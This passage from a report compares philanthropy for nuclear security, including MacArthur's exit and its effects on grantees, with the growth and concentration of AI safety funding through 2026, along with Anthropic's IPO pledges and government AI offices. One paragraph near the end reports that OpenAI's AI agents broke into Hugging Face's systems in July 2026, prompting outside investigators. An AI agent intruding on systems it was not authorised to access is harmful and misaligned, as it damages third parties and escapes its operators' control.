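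MacArthur's closing grants suggest that the 2021 figure was incomplete. By early 2022, 28 organizations had received $21.3 million in these grants, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. If MacArthur approved most of them in 2021, the map's total leaves only about $6 million for all other donors combined. Carnegie alone had planned to give about $8 million in 2020.

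Large multi-year grants also distort the yearly figures, because the whole amount counts in the year the foundation approves it. MacArthur's grants for weapons work fell from $11.5 million in 2008 to $4.4 million in 2009, while Carnegie's rose from $5.7 million to $10.3 million, though neither foundation had changed its mind about the field. The funders group attributed much of the 2009 fall in total peace and security giving to MacArthur's multi-year grants for Asian security and science policy, which were counted in full in 2008.

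The map also combines US government funding with private donations, according to the Maryland Philanthropy Network's *Peace and Security Funding Index*, so its totals cover more than foundation grants. Its largest entry under nuclear issues is money from the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a former government agency, for storing spent nuclear fuel. Including government money helps explain why the map's totals for 2017 and 2018 are so much higher than the printed ones.

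*Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, used the map to report that less than 1% of peace and security funding in 2021 went to nuclear issues. That percentage may also reflect government money. If nuclear work received $27.2 million, total funding must have exceeded $2.7 billion, but foundations gave only $377 million to all peace and security work in 2018.

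When a grant covers more than one subject, such as nuclear weapons and diplomacy, the index adds its full value to each category, which inflates the nuclear total. Nuclear grants with vague descriptions can end up under "other", which makes the total too low.

The printed figures are less dramatic than the map's. In 2022 dollars, foundations gave about $55 million in 2008, $37 million in 2013 and $57 million in 2017. The definitions changed between these reports, but the figures suggest a dip after Ford left and a recovery once MacArthur had made its big bet. Most of the long decline had happened earlier. Benedict's estimate for the period around 2000 is about $68 million, less than half of the 1984 total for the prevention of war, which was a broader category. This fall came before any of the best-known departures had affected the total.

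### How large was MacArthur's share?

MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for nongovernmental groups working on nuclear issues. Toma's figures of $15 million from MacArthur and $47 million from all foundations imply a share of 32%.

Most of the difference probably comes from how people calculated MacArthur's yearly giving. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the big bet had made $104 million in grants since 2014. Over the seven years to 2020, that is $14.9 million a year, which matches Toma's average. Longley and Inside Philanthropy both give about $20 million a year, roughly the same total divided by five. At $20 million a year, MacArthur's share of Toma's total would be 43%. The remaining gap may come from how the field was defined, because MacArthur's estimate covered mainly American groups.

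The lower figure is the better average for 2014–2020, and the higher one may be closer to what the programme paid when it was fully running. Both are well above the 21% of weapons grants that MacArthur supplied in 2008 and 2009. MacArthur increased its nuclear giving as Ford and Hewlett left, which kept the field's total funding up but made the field more dependent on MacArthur.

A field-wide average also doesn't show how much individual groups depended on one donor. In 2021 MacArthur supplied $400,000, a quarter of the $1.6 million budget of the Arms Control Association, which had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time employees. Toma mapped the field's grants and found several organizations that had few major donors besides MacArthur.

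### What happened to the grantees

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) is the most detailed study of the exit's effects. Between December 2022 and July 2024, evaluators held 32 interviews with grantees and 30 with outside experts and funders, speaking to 68 people in all. They also read grant reports and counted publications and events.

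MacArthur had divided most of its closing grants among four purposes: bringing new people into the field, challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence, studying the security risks of expanding nuclear power, and preserving the field's core organizations. The last received the most, $12.8 million for ten organizations. All ten tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half replaced at least some of MacArthur's funding. A couple of the ten thought their organization or the field was in crisis, a couple felt confident, and most were anxious but hopeful.

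The evaluators rated this part of the programme as having made "good progress", their highest score. But the study does not give the size of the replacement grants. An organization that lost $400,000 a year and found $40,000 would count as a success, as would one that replaced the full amount. "Nearly half" of the ten organizations is also only about four, so one more or one fewer would change the result considerably.

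The study has no comparison group either. MacArthur chose the ten because it considered them essential to the field, and gave them flexible money and time to find other donors. Organizations with those advantages should do better than average after losing a donor, so their results are weak evidence about the dozens of other groups the big bet had supported. The evaluators also can't show that the closing grants helped, since some of the ten might have found new donors without them. The last interviews took place in July 2024, when some grantees had only just stopped spending MacArthur's money, so a group that ran out of savings in 2025 would not appear as a failure.

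Toma had predicted a severe loss of experts, but there is little firm evidence about jobs, and the evaluation contains no count of how many people left. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funding. If that pattern was common, it undid part of what the closing grants had paid for, $5.5 million of which was meant to bring in new people. It would also worsen the loss of expertise over time, because the people who remain are closer to retirement.

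Some organizations lost little. Tierney called the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation "very stable" and said it would adjust, but Rachel Bronson of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said the exit was already "disruptive" in early 2024. Both spoke publicly while hoping for support from other donors, so each had a reason to sound either dependable or in need.

### Why MacArthur left

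MacArthur explained that it could no longer see a way to reach its goal. Valerie Chang, who ran the nuclear programme, told Inside Philanthropy that neither the foundation's grants nor events outside it offered "a line of sight to our ultimate Big Bet goal". ORS Impact, the evaluator MacArthur had hired, came to a similar conclusion.

They were almost certainly right that the goal was out of reach. MacArthur estimated that the world had about 2,000 tons of weapons-usable material. Eliminating it by 2025 would have required the agreement of every nuclear-armed government, several of which were expanding their arsenals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out that experts had been working on the problem since the 1960s. But MacArthur did not necessarily have to leave the field. Kimball found it "puzzling" that the board had not chosen a different target, since the same evaluation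 found evidence of results in other areas. The evaluators warned readers not to treat their findings as a judgement of the whole nuclear field.

Many people in the field thought the MacArthur Foundation simply had new priorities. John Palfrey became president in 2019 and began a review of its programmes. The following year Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear work, left to run the Ploughshares Fund, so the foundation no longer had an experienced advocate for that work. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a think tank that had received MacArthur grants, called the decision to leave the field "the latest in a sad progression". In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, he noted that the foundation's assets had grown with the stock market, so it could have afforded to stay. He wrote that "Fashions change in grant making, as elsewhere," and believed that the foundation's new leaders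 preferred to work on homelessness and other problems.

Another explanation is that nuclear groups had made a poor case for themselves. Some of their leaders said they had failed to show the public, or potential donors, how nuclear weapons affected their lives. The 2024 evaluation describes a field that lacked a shared identity, had been led by the same people for decades, and had not built public support for its policies. A few outside observers suspected that MacArthur had seen too little effect for its money. Chang disagreed, saying that the field had a strong record but had not attracted the attention it deserved from other large funders.

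The change in priorities seems the most important of these causes. The failed goal explains the timing of MacArthur's decision in 2020, but MacArthur had funded nuclear work for thirty years before it adopted the goal and could have continued without it. The weak public case may partly explain why no trustee or senior manager insisted on continuing. Few later trustees would have had the nuclear policy experience that Jerome Wiesner brought to the board when the programme began.

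A strong point in MacArthur's favour is that it had announced from the beginning that all four big bets would end, and the other three were due to finish between 2024 and 2026. The nuclear programme ended earlier than planned, but it would have needed a new board decision within a few years anyway. Palfrey said in 2024 that he expected the foundation to remain in both climate work and peace and security in some form, but he did not announce a new nuclear programme.

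### Can an exit improve a field?

Some people argued that the loss could do good. Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group and wanted more money for the field, criticized funders who keep a weak organization on "philanthropic life-support" out of habit, pride or friendship, giving it enough money to survive but too little to do good work. When a large donor leaves, groups have a reason to merge or close, and new donors can shape what remains. Toma mentioned two campaign groups, Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, that were about to merge. Some grantees whom MacArthur's evaluators interviewed also hoped a shake-up would help.

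Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security* gives a more cautious version of this argument. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, paid for Toma's study partly to find out whether the exit had put any important projects in danger. If it had not, donors considering replacing MacArthur's funding could use their own money better elsewhere. Replacing the funding automatically may preserve weak projects along with strong ones.

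But the argument assumes that weak organizations close first, and the earlier exits give little reason to expect this. After Jones left, Benedict observed that competition for grants encouraged even very small organizations to emphasize their differences and resist merging. Organizations that survive a shortage often have savings, famous names or skilled fundraisers. When MacArthur withdrew, the newcomers who were supposed to bring different ideas were reportedly among the first to leave, which is nearly the opposite of what a shake-up should do.

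Krepon objected to the idea of a decisive result. In his view, nuclear danger needs constant management, and each year without a nuclear explosion is a success for the people working to prevent one. Neither side of the argument can easily test this, because the year might have passed without an explosion even if nobody had made any grants. Donors also cannot easily tell which organizations prevent disasters, so they have no reliable way to choose the best ones to keep funding when money runs short.

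### Donors after MacArthur

Longview was starting a nuclear programme under the former Carnegie grantmaker Carl Robichaud, and Toma expected it to give about $10 million a year. That would replace about two-thirds of MacArthur's $15 million. If every other donor kept giving the same amount, foundations would give $42 million a year in total, about 11% less than before.

Published figures for the remaining donors cover different years. The amounts given to the Nuclear Threat Initiative come from Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, which compiles tax filings. These amounts may include money for the initiative's work on biological threats.

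| Donor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Longview | About $10 million a year (planned) | From 2022 |
| Carnegie Corporation | About $8 million for nuclear issues (planned) | 2020 |
| Ploughshares Fund | Nearly $3 million in more than 40 grants | March–September 2020 |
| Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation | $21.0 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2020–2022 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $14.3 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2020–2023 |
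| Peter G. Peterson Foundation | $9.0 million to the Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2021–2024 |

Carnegie Corporation of New York kept making grants after MacArthur's last round. It lists $1.3 million for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and $550,000 for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists among its 2023 grants for international peace and security. The Skoll Foundation, which supports Ploughshares, said in early 2024 that it had no plans to change its nuclear work.

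The Nuclear Threat Initiative is in a much better position than in 2002, with 50 recorded institutional donors since 2019, but the three in the table gave almost two-thirds of the $68.7 million total. Smaller groups have found it harder to replace a large grant. The Prospect Hill Foundation's *2023 Grants* lists $60,000 for the Arms Control Association, including $50,000 for "Securing Institutional Future". The association would need six or seven grants of that size a year to replace its annual funding from MacArthur.

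Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an obvious opportunity for funders to return. Russian leaders made nuclear threats, and the war received constant news coverage. Bronson reported "huge growth in interest" among the Bulletin's readers under 35. Some donors responded with grants. Prospect Hill, for example, gave Global Zero $25,000 to help prevent nuclear escalation in Ukraine.

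There is little sign that the invasion raised total funding. MacArthur made its final 14 closing grants later that year, and its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* confirmed that it would still leave the field. Longview was the most important new donor, but it had joined the funders' group several years before the invasion, so the war does not explain its interest. The Buffett foundation's grants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative averaged $7 million a year, the same amount it had given to all peace and security work in 2013. In 2024 MacArthur's evaluators still described a field with fewer resources than before.

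Foundations responded weakly to the invasion of Ukraine compared with the early 1980s, when their grants roughly tripled between 1982 and 1984. One possible reason is that donors in the early 1980s could support or try to influence the freeze campaign, while the invasion frightened many people but did not produce a similar campaign. Another is that foundations which had closed their nuclear programmes no longer employed anyone who knew the field well enough to recommend grants quickly.

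No reliable total exists yet for 2025 or 2026 because foundations report their grants slowly, but demand for money has clearly exceeded supply. The consortium of nuclear funders Longview describes could pay for only a small part of the proposals it thought promising. The field still depends on very few sources. If Longview gives what it planned and Carnegie continues at its 2020 level, together they will supply about 43% of the $42 million that Toma projected, close to the 42% of weapons grants that MacArthur and Carnegie supplied in 2008 and 2009. But Longview raises its money from a number of individual donors, so it may be less vulnerable than MacArthur was to one board changing its mind.

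## 2014–2026: Donors to AI safety and where their money comes from

By one estimate, donors and companies together spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. In 2026, donors alone expect to give about $1.85 billion. Private nuclear funding never grew on this scale, even during the alarm of the early 1980s. But one couple supplies about half of the AI money, a larger share than any published estimate gives for MacArthur's part of nuclear grants. Several other large donors worry about the products of the AI companies their fortunes depend on.

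### Two institutes and their first donors

In 2014 nearly all work on AI safety took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which together spent $1.75 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that encourages giving where evidence suggests it does the most good, published this figure in a survey of the field's budgets in early 2017. Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years and reached $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations did some AI safety work. The survey gives two forecasts for 2017, $9.09 million in its main table and $10.5 million in a later list, and its author called the 2017 data "a very loose guess". Companies' own researchers accounted for about $2.1 million of the lower forecast, leaving about $7 million for everyone else.

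The field already depended on a few grants. Most of the money for academic research came through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, and the survey warned of a possible "funding cliff" when those grants ended in 2018. Other donors had started giving by then. *Timeline of AI safety* records that several people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly distributes the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. That grant was about three times the survey's forecast for the whole field, though it was paid over three years.

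The largest single gift also came from cryptocurrency. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI tokens worth about $665 million. FLI's published grants for 2025 came to only $7.08 million, so an organization that receives a huge donation does not necessarily give out much in grants.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, briefly became one of the field's largest donors. In February 2022 FTX's foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion, for work on AI, pandemics and other dangers to humanity's long-term future. By September it had committed about $160 million. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety organizations because money seemed plentiful.

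FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of its promised grants. The managers of the bankrupt company then tried to recover money from charities. Effective Ventures, the legal parent of CEA and several related projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, gave back $1.25 million. The managers also went to court to get records of $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety. Ted Turner's nuclear grantees had lost expected income when his shares fell, but they did not have to return past grants.

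Bankman-Fried's largest payment to an AI organization was an investment of about $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to repay FTX's customers and other creditors.

Other donors at first replaced only part of the missing grants. Within about a month, Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which at the time distributed money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, offered them quick decisions. But Open Philanthropy also paused most new commitments in this area until late January 2023, and then set a higher standard for them. Its resources had shrunk because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell about 64% in 2022. The field's two richest sources of money had therefore fallen in the same year, one because of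 fraud and the other because of the stock market. People who had entered the field during the boom had to compete for a smaller sum.

Meta's shares nearly tripled in 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that grants for AI safety came to $111.2 million in 2024. This includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI, so other funders gave about $91 million. Their total was less than the minimum the Future Fund had planned to give in 2022, though that plan also covered other subjects. The large increase came in 2025, about three years after the collapse.

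### Who gives now

The table gives Manifund's figures as of November 2026. Coefficient Giving is the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in November 2025.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Stake in OpenAI |
| Longview | 60 | 200 | Donors it advises |
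| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Existing assets |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn; Moskovitz since 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient and others |
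| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Users of its website |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Public donations |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

If these expectations are right, giving will more than triple in a year, and Coefficient's share will fall from 72% to 54% because the other funders' combined giving will grow faster.

Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Lightcone Commons, BlueDot and Manifund mostly pass on other people's money, but removing all three would lower the 2026 total by only 3%.

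The $1 billion for Coefficient is a much larger source of uncertainty, because it covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. By November 1, Coefficient's public database listed $287 million for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts. Coefficient has also announced three grants missing from the database: $160 million for an organization called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might act against their operators, and $10 million for a new institute. Together, these total about $527 million. Using that figure instead of $1 billion would reduce the overall total to about $1.38 billion and Coefficient's share to 38%. Both estimates are probably too low, because they include only ten months of visible grants from Coefficient but a full year for everyone else.

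Moskovitz also pays for part of what other funders give. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and promised about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient spends $1 billion and nearly all of it comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple's share is about 56%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appears to have nearly doubled its grants, but the increase came from Moskovitz. Tallinn's part of the main round, $34.1 million, is almost the same as the fund's total for 2025. The fund's growth therefore did little to reduce the field's dependence on one couple.

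Several of the other 2026 figures are targets. Longview removed its $200 million goal from its website. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not published a list of recipients by November. That programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of its money may count as AI safety funding.

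Most of the large donors were giving before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject at the end of 2022. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for 74% of the expected total for 2026. Longview, which also advises donors, may be bringing in new ones, and Beckers promised €50 million in September 2026. But most of the increase comes from people who were already convinced, whereas many of the foundations that paid for nuclear work in the 1980s were new to the field. Public concern about AI has so far brought in relatively few large donors, so the current ones may keep giving even if that concern fades.

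### What the donors' wealth depends on

Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune comes mainly from Facebook. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, was "eager to accelerate" its giving in early 2026, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, which also describes preparations for larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

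AI safety will have to share this growth with other causes. Coefficient and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028 to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). A donor that can promise that much to one cause is probably not close to running out of money for another. But if Meta's shares fell as they did in 2022, the couple would have to choose between causes, and the health programmes have a public commitment for two more years.

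Tallinn's wealth began with Skype, but he also led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) invested in the same round. At least five of the funders in the table therefore get part of their money from early Anthropic investors. These investors may have since sold or donated some of their shares. Any they kept should be worth far more now, which may help explain why some of them can give so much more in 2026.

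The OpenAI Foundation is more exposed than any of these donors, because most of its wealth is a stake of about a quarter of OpenAI. If OpenAI's value falls, the foundation can keep giving by selling shares, but each grant would use up more of the stake.

Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support. In October 2026, it announced a new standard practice of immediately donating any shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will by default keep a stake in the companies, so neither should have a financial reason to favour policies that help those companies. Coefficient expects the investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the value of the shares is uncertain. The foundation confirmed the arrangement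 in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

The policy addresses a concern about conflicts of interest, but it does not reduce how much AI safety funding depends on stock prices, because it applies only to investments that Coefficient recommends and not to the couple's Meta shares. Under the policy, profits from a successful AI safety company will also pay for mosquito nets instead of more AI safety work.

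### Anthropic's listing and the founders' pledges

Anthropic's founders and employees may be the next large source of money. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18, 2026. Its seven co-founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have pledged 80% of them to philanthropy. Each one-dollar change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.35 billion, which is more than twice what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

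| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026, latest private price | about $59 | $79 billion |
| November 18, offer price | $83 | $112 billion |
| November 19, opening price | $111.50 | $151 billion |
| November 23, closing price | $87.64 | $118 billion |
| December 4 | about $120 | $163 billion |

The October figure comes from Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026), and the November prices come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The December price is calculated from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), which put the shares about 45% above the offer price.

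The pledges do not bind the founders. Anthropic told investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom. A founder could give the money to a private foundation, give it directly to charities, or keep it. Founders often keep shares to retain control of their company, but that reason is weaker here. Through a special share, Anthropic's founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and each can give away up to 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a part in that control.

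Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the origins of the Nunn-Lugar law, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thought AI donors might act faster than earlier ones because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Both claims could be right if the founders give large sums soon but much less than 80%.

Employees are likely to give sooner. Compton (2026) put the combined holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. According to Canelakes, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, or roughly a tenth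 of what they own, and that the company's match would add $53 billion.

Little of this can reach a charity yet. Most holders cannot sell until mid-May 2027, 180 days after the offering, unless the company's first-quarter results end the restriction sooner. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. The draft prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allowed some existing shareholders to sell in the offering, so a few people may already have cash. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account whose holder takes a tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The donor cannot take the shares back, but the law sets no date by which the fund must pay a working charity.

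The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a separate part of the company's giving, owns 846.8 million shares, worth $74 billion on November 23. Anthropic announced the fund during a debate about how to distribute the wealth that AI creates, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). The fund may support nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, including workers affected by AI. Anthropic has not published a timetable for payments.

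These sums are not forecasts of AI safety funding, because the money may go to other causes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge as a response to extreme concentration of wealth, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive part of the employees' money. But if even 1% of the founders' pledge, valued at the offer price, went to AI safety, it would come to $1.1 billion, about twice the field's 2025 total.

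### Funds that closed during the boom

Three small sources of AI safety money ended or never materialized while total funding was growing. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which CEA started in 2017 and which closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants worth about $35 million, many of them to individuals and new projects that larger funders would not examine. Its departing managers said they had met institutional resistance to some grants, including those for individuals, companies and work close to policy.

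The fund had declined well before it closed. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, when it made 20 grants instead of its usual 100 to 200. About $2.8 million of its remaining money will go to existing applicants, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had published no grants by November.

Other funders have more than replaced the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants. BlueDot Impact, which began by teaching courses on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, almost all of them that year. But a single Coefficient grant in 2025 provided $25.6 million of the $71 million BlueDot has raised, and BlueDot has taken over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers. The Fund had given applicants a decision-maker separate from Coefficient, the dominant donor, and BlueDot depends more on Coefficient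 than the Fund did.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, set up a fund of more than $10 million in October 2023. It distributed most of the money in 2024 and 2025, announced no new recipients in 2026, and now says that the remainder will go to narrow research projects. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. It seems not to have carried out that plan, which it has removed from its website. The foundation's total grants still rose from $4 million in its first year to more than $60 million by 2025, so McCaleb had not run out of money.

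These exits were far smaller than MacArthur's departure from nuclear work. The Long-Term Future Fund's usual $5–6 million a year was about 1% of what the listed funders gave in 2025, while MacArthur had supplied between a third and almost half of nuclear grants. The exits are weak evidence of a decline, but they show that particular kinds of recipient can lose funding even while the total grows.

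Schmidt Sciences might be a more important warning. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Schmidt had neither named a successor nor announced awards from any of its three calls for proposals that year. MacArthur also lost the director of its nuclear programme shortly before it decided to leave the field. But Schmidt may just be slow, and in November it was still recruiting researchers to work on trustworthy AI.

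### Few people to spend it

Grantmaking requires people to find projects, judge them and check later whether they worked. In late 2025, three people at Coefficient handled its grants for technical AI safety research, which totaled more than $140 million that year. Julian Hazell, who works there, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluated AI safety grants.

A shortage of staff seems to have been holding back Coefficient's spending. Its grants for technical research grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025 while the team tripled, and Hazell reported that the benefit per dollar stayed about the same. If the team had already funded the best projects, the extra money should have gone to worse ones. But the estimate comes from the people who chose the grants, and most research grants take longer than a year to judge.

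The field has added staff since then. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 full-time staff at the funders in the table, including people in operations and communications. That is about $13 million in expected grants per staff member. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people for a programme that Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026.

With so few evaluators, making a few large grants is easier than making many small ones. Coefficient's grant to Resolution alone exceeds the estimate for the whole field in 2024. In September Coefficient also began looking for founders of new organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which implies that it does not have enough good projects for the money it wants to spend.

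Small applicants have the opposite problem. One new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications for $1 million in grants and funded 33 of them. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Private donors give far more to AI safety than to nuclear work, but much of that money does not reach small projects, because checking a small project takes almost as much work as checking a large one.

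Rapid growth also strained the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks part-time evaluators to recommend grants. It had expected to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million. The head of the company that runs the process said it had caused "confusion and uncertainty" and delayed decisions, and that some projects the evaluators recommended did not receive money.

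Donors can save some of this labour by paying for results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a $5–20 million prize for starting independently supervised inspections in which AI companies examine each other's security. The fund does not need to decide in advance who can start them. Prizes work less well for open-ended research, where nobody can describe the result beforehand, and for people who need a salary while they work.

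A shortage of evaluators may delay a fade in spending, because money that donors cannot spend in a good year remains available in a bad one. But the shortage can also make a fade harder to reverse, because if a large donor dismissed its specialists, others could not easily hire enough people to take over its grants. This happened to some extent in nuclear work after MacArthur left.

### Objections to a dominant donor

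Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who studies how people talk about technology, has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She argues that much of their money comes from a small circle connected with effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By her count they had given more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. On this view the field is overfunded, and concern about AI looks widespread partly because a few rich people are paying many organizations to express the same worry. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had taken up her research.

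Weiss-Blatt is right that the funding is concentrated. By Manifund's own figures, Coefficient provided almost three-quarters of the 2025 total. Many organizations depend on it even more heavily. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, wrote in early 2025 that many received about 80% of their budgets from Good Ventures. Manifund has also recorded grants from more than 800 AI safety funders, but most of these funders must be small, since one provides so much of the total.

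In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended its role. He called guardrails for AI "a really natural role for philanthropy to play" because governments move more slowly, and said "you don't necessarily want" companies "regulating themselves". Berger sees donors as paying for a public good until regulators are ready to take over.

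Berger's answer is a good response to the claim that the field has too much money. If few others will pay for outside checks on AI companies, one donor's large share may mean only that others give too little. The source of a group's money also does not show whether its warnings are correct. But Berger does not address what happens if the donor is wrong or leaves.

Some critics worry about the influence of donors who have a stake in AI companies and fund the people who examine those companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Tallinn, the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, was an early investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. The article acknowledges that SaferAI has issued three downgrades, but argues that the arrangement is a problem whatever the ratings are. It says that rules in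 medicine would require both sides to disclose such ties.

In July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organizations, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025. Philanthropy had paid for this expertise before it was needed, much as Carnegie and MacArthur had paid for the experts behind the Nunn-Lugar law. Berger told Semafor, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," when asked whether Coefficient was too close to AI companies.

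People in the field make a more practical complaint about what a dominant donor will not fund. According to Todd, by early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, many think tanks outside the United States, and research on whether AI systems could have feelings. As a private foundation, it also cannot pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Coefficient has estimated that the projects it recommends to other donors are typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as the least effective AI safety work that Good Ventures still funds. If so, money from a new donor with different limits would achieve more than the same sum from Good Ventures.

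Money from Anthropic's founders and staff may not fill these gaps. Some people expect it to favour technical research that AI companies can use, and to neglect campaigns to slow or stop AI development. The Astralis Foundation is one alternative. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It plans to raise about $100 million in 2026, about 5% of the expected total.

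## 2023–2026: AI safety in government budgets, law and company spending

Threat-reduction budgets outlasted public interest in nuclear weapons partly because several departments had their own staff, budget lines and unfinished tasks. Governments have only begun to build similar support for AI safety. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an office that tests or supervises advanced AI models, but only the European office enforces a law. AI companies probably spend more on safety than these three offices do, but they have commercial reasons to address only some of the risks.

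### Three public offices

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest budget | £60 million planned for 2026/27; £120 million more announced | $10 million for 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 | Part of a Commission department's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very few; $10 million might pay for 40 | About 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety |
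| Legal basis | Decision by ministers | Decision by the Commerce Department | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Possible without a vote by legislators | Closure or a new purpose | Closure or a new purpose | Fewer staff or weak enforcement |

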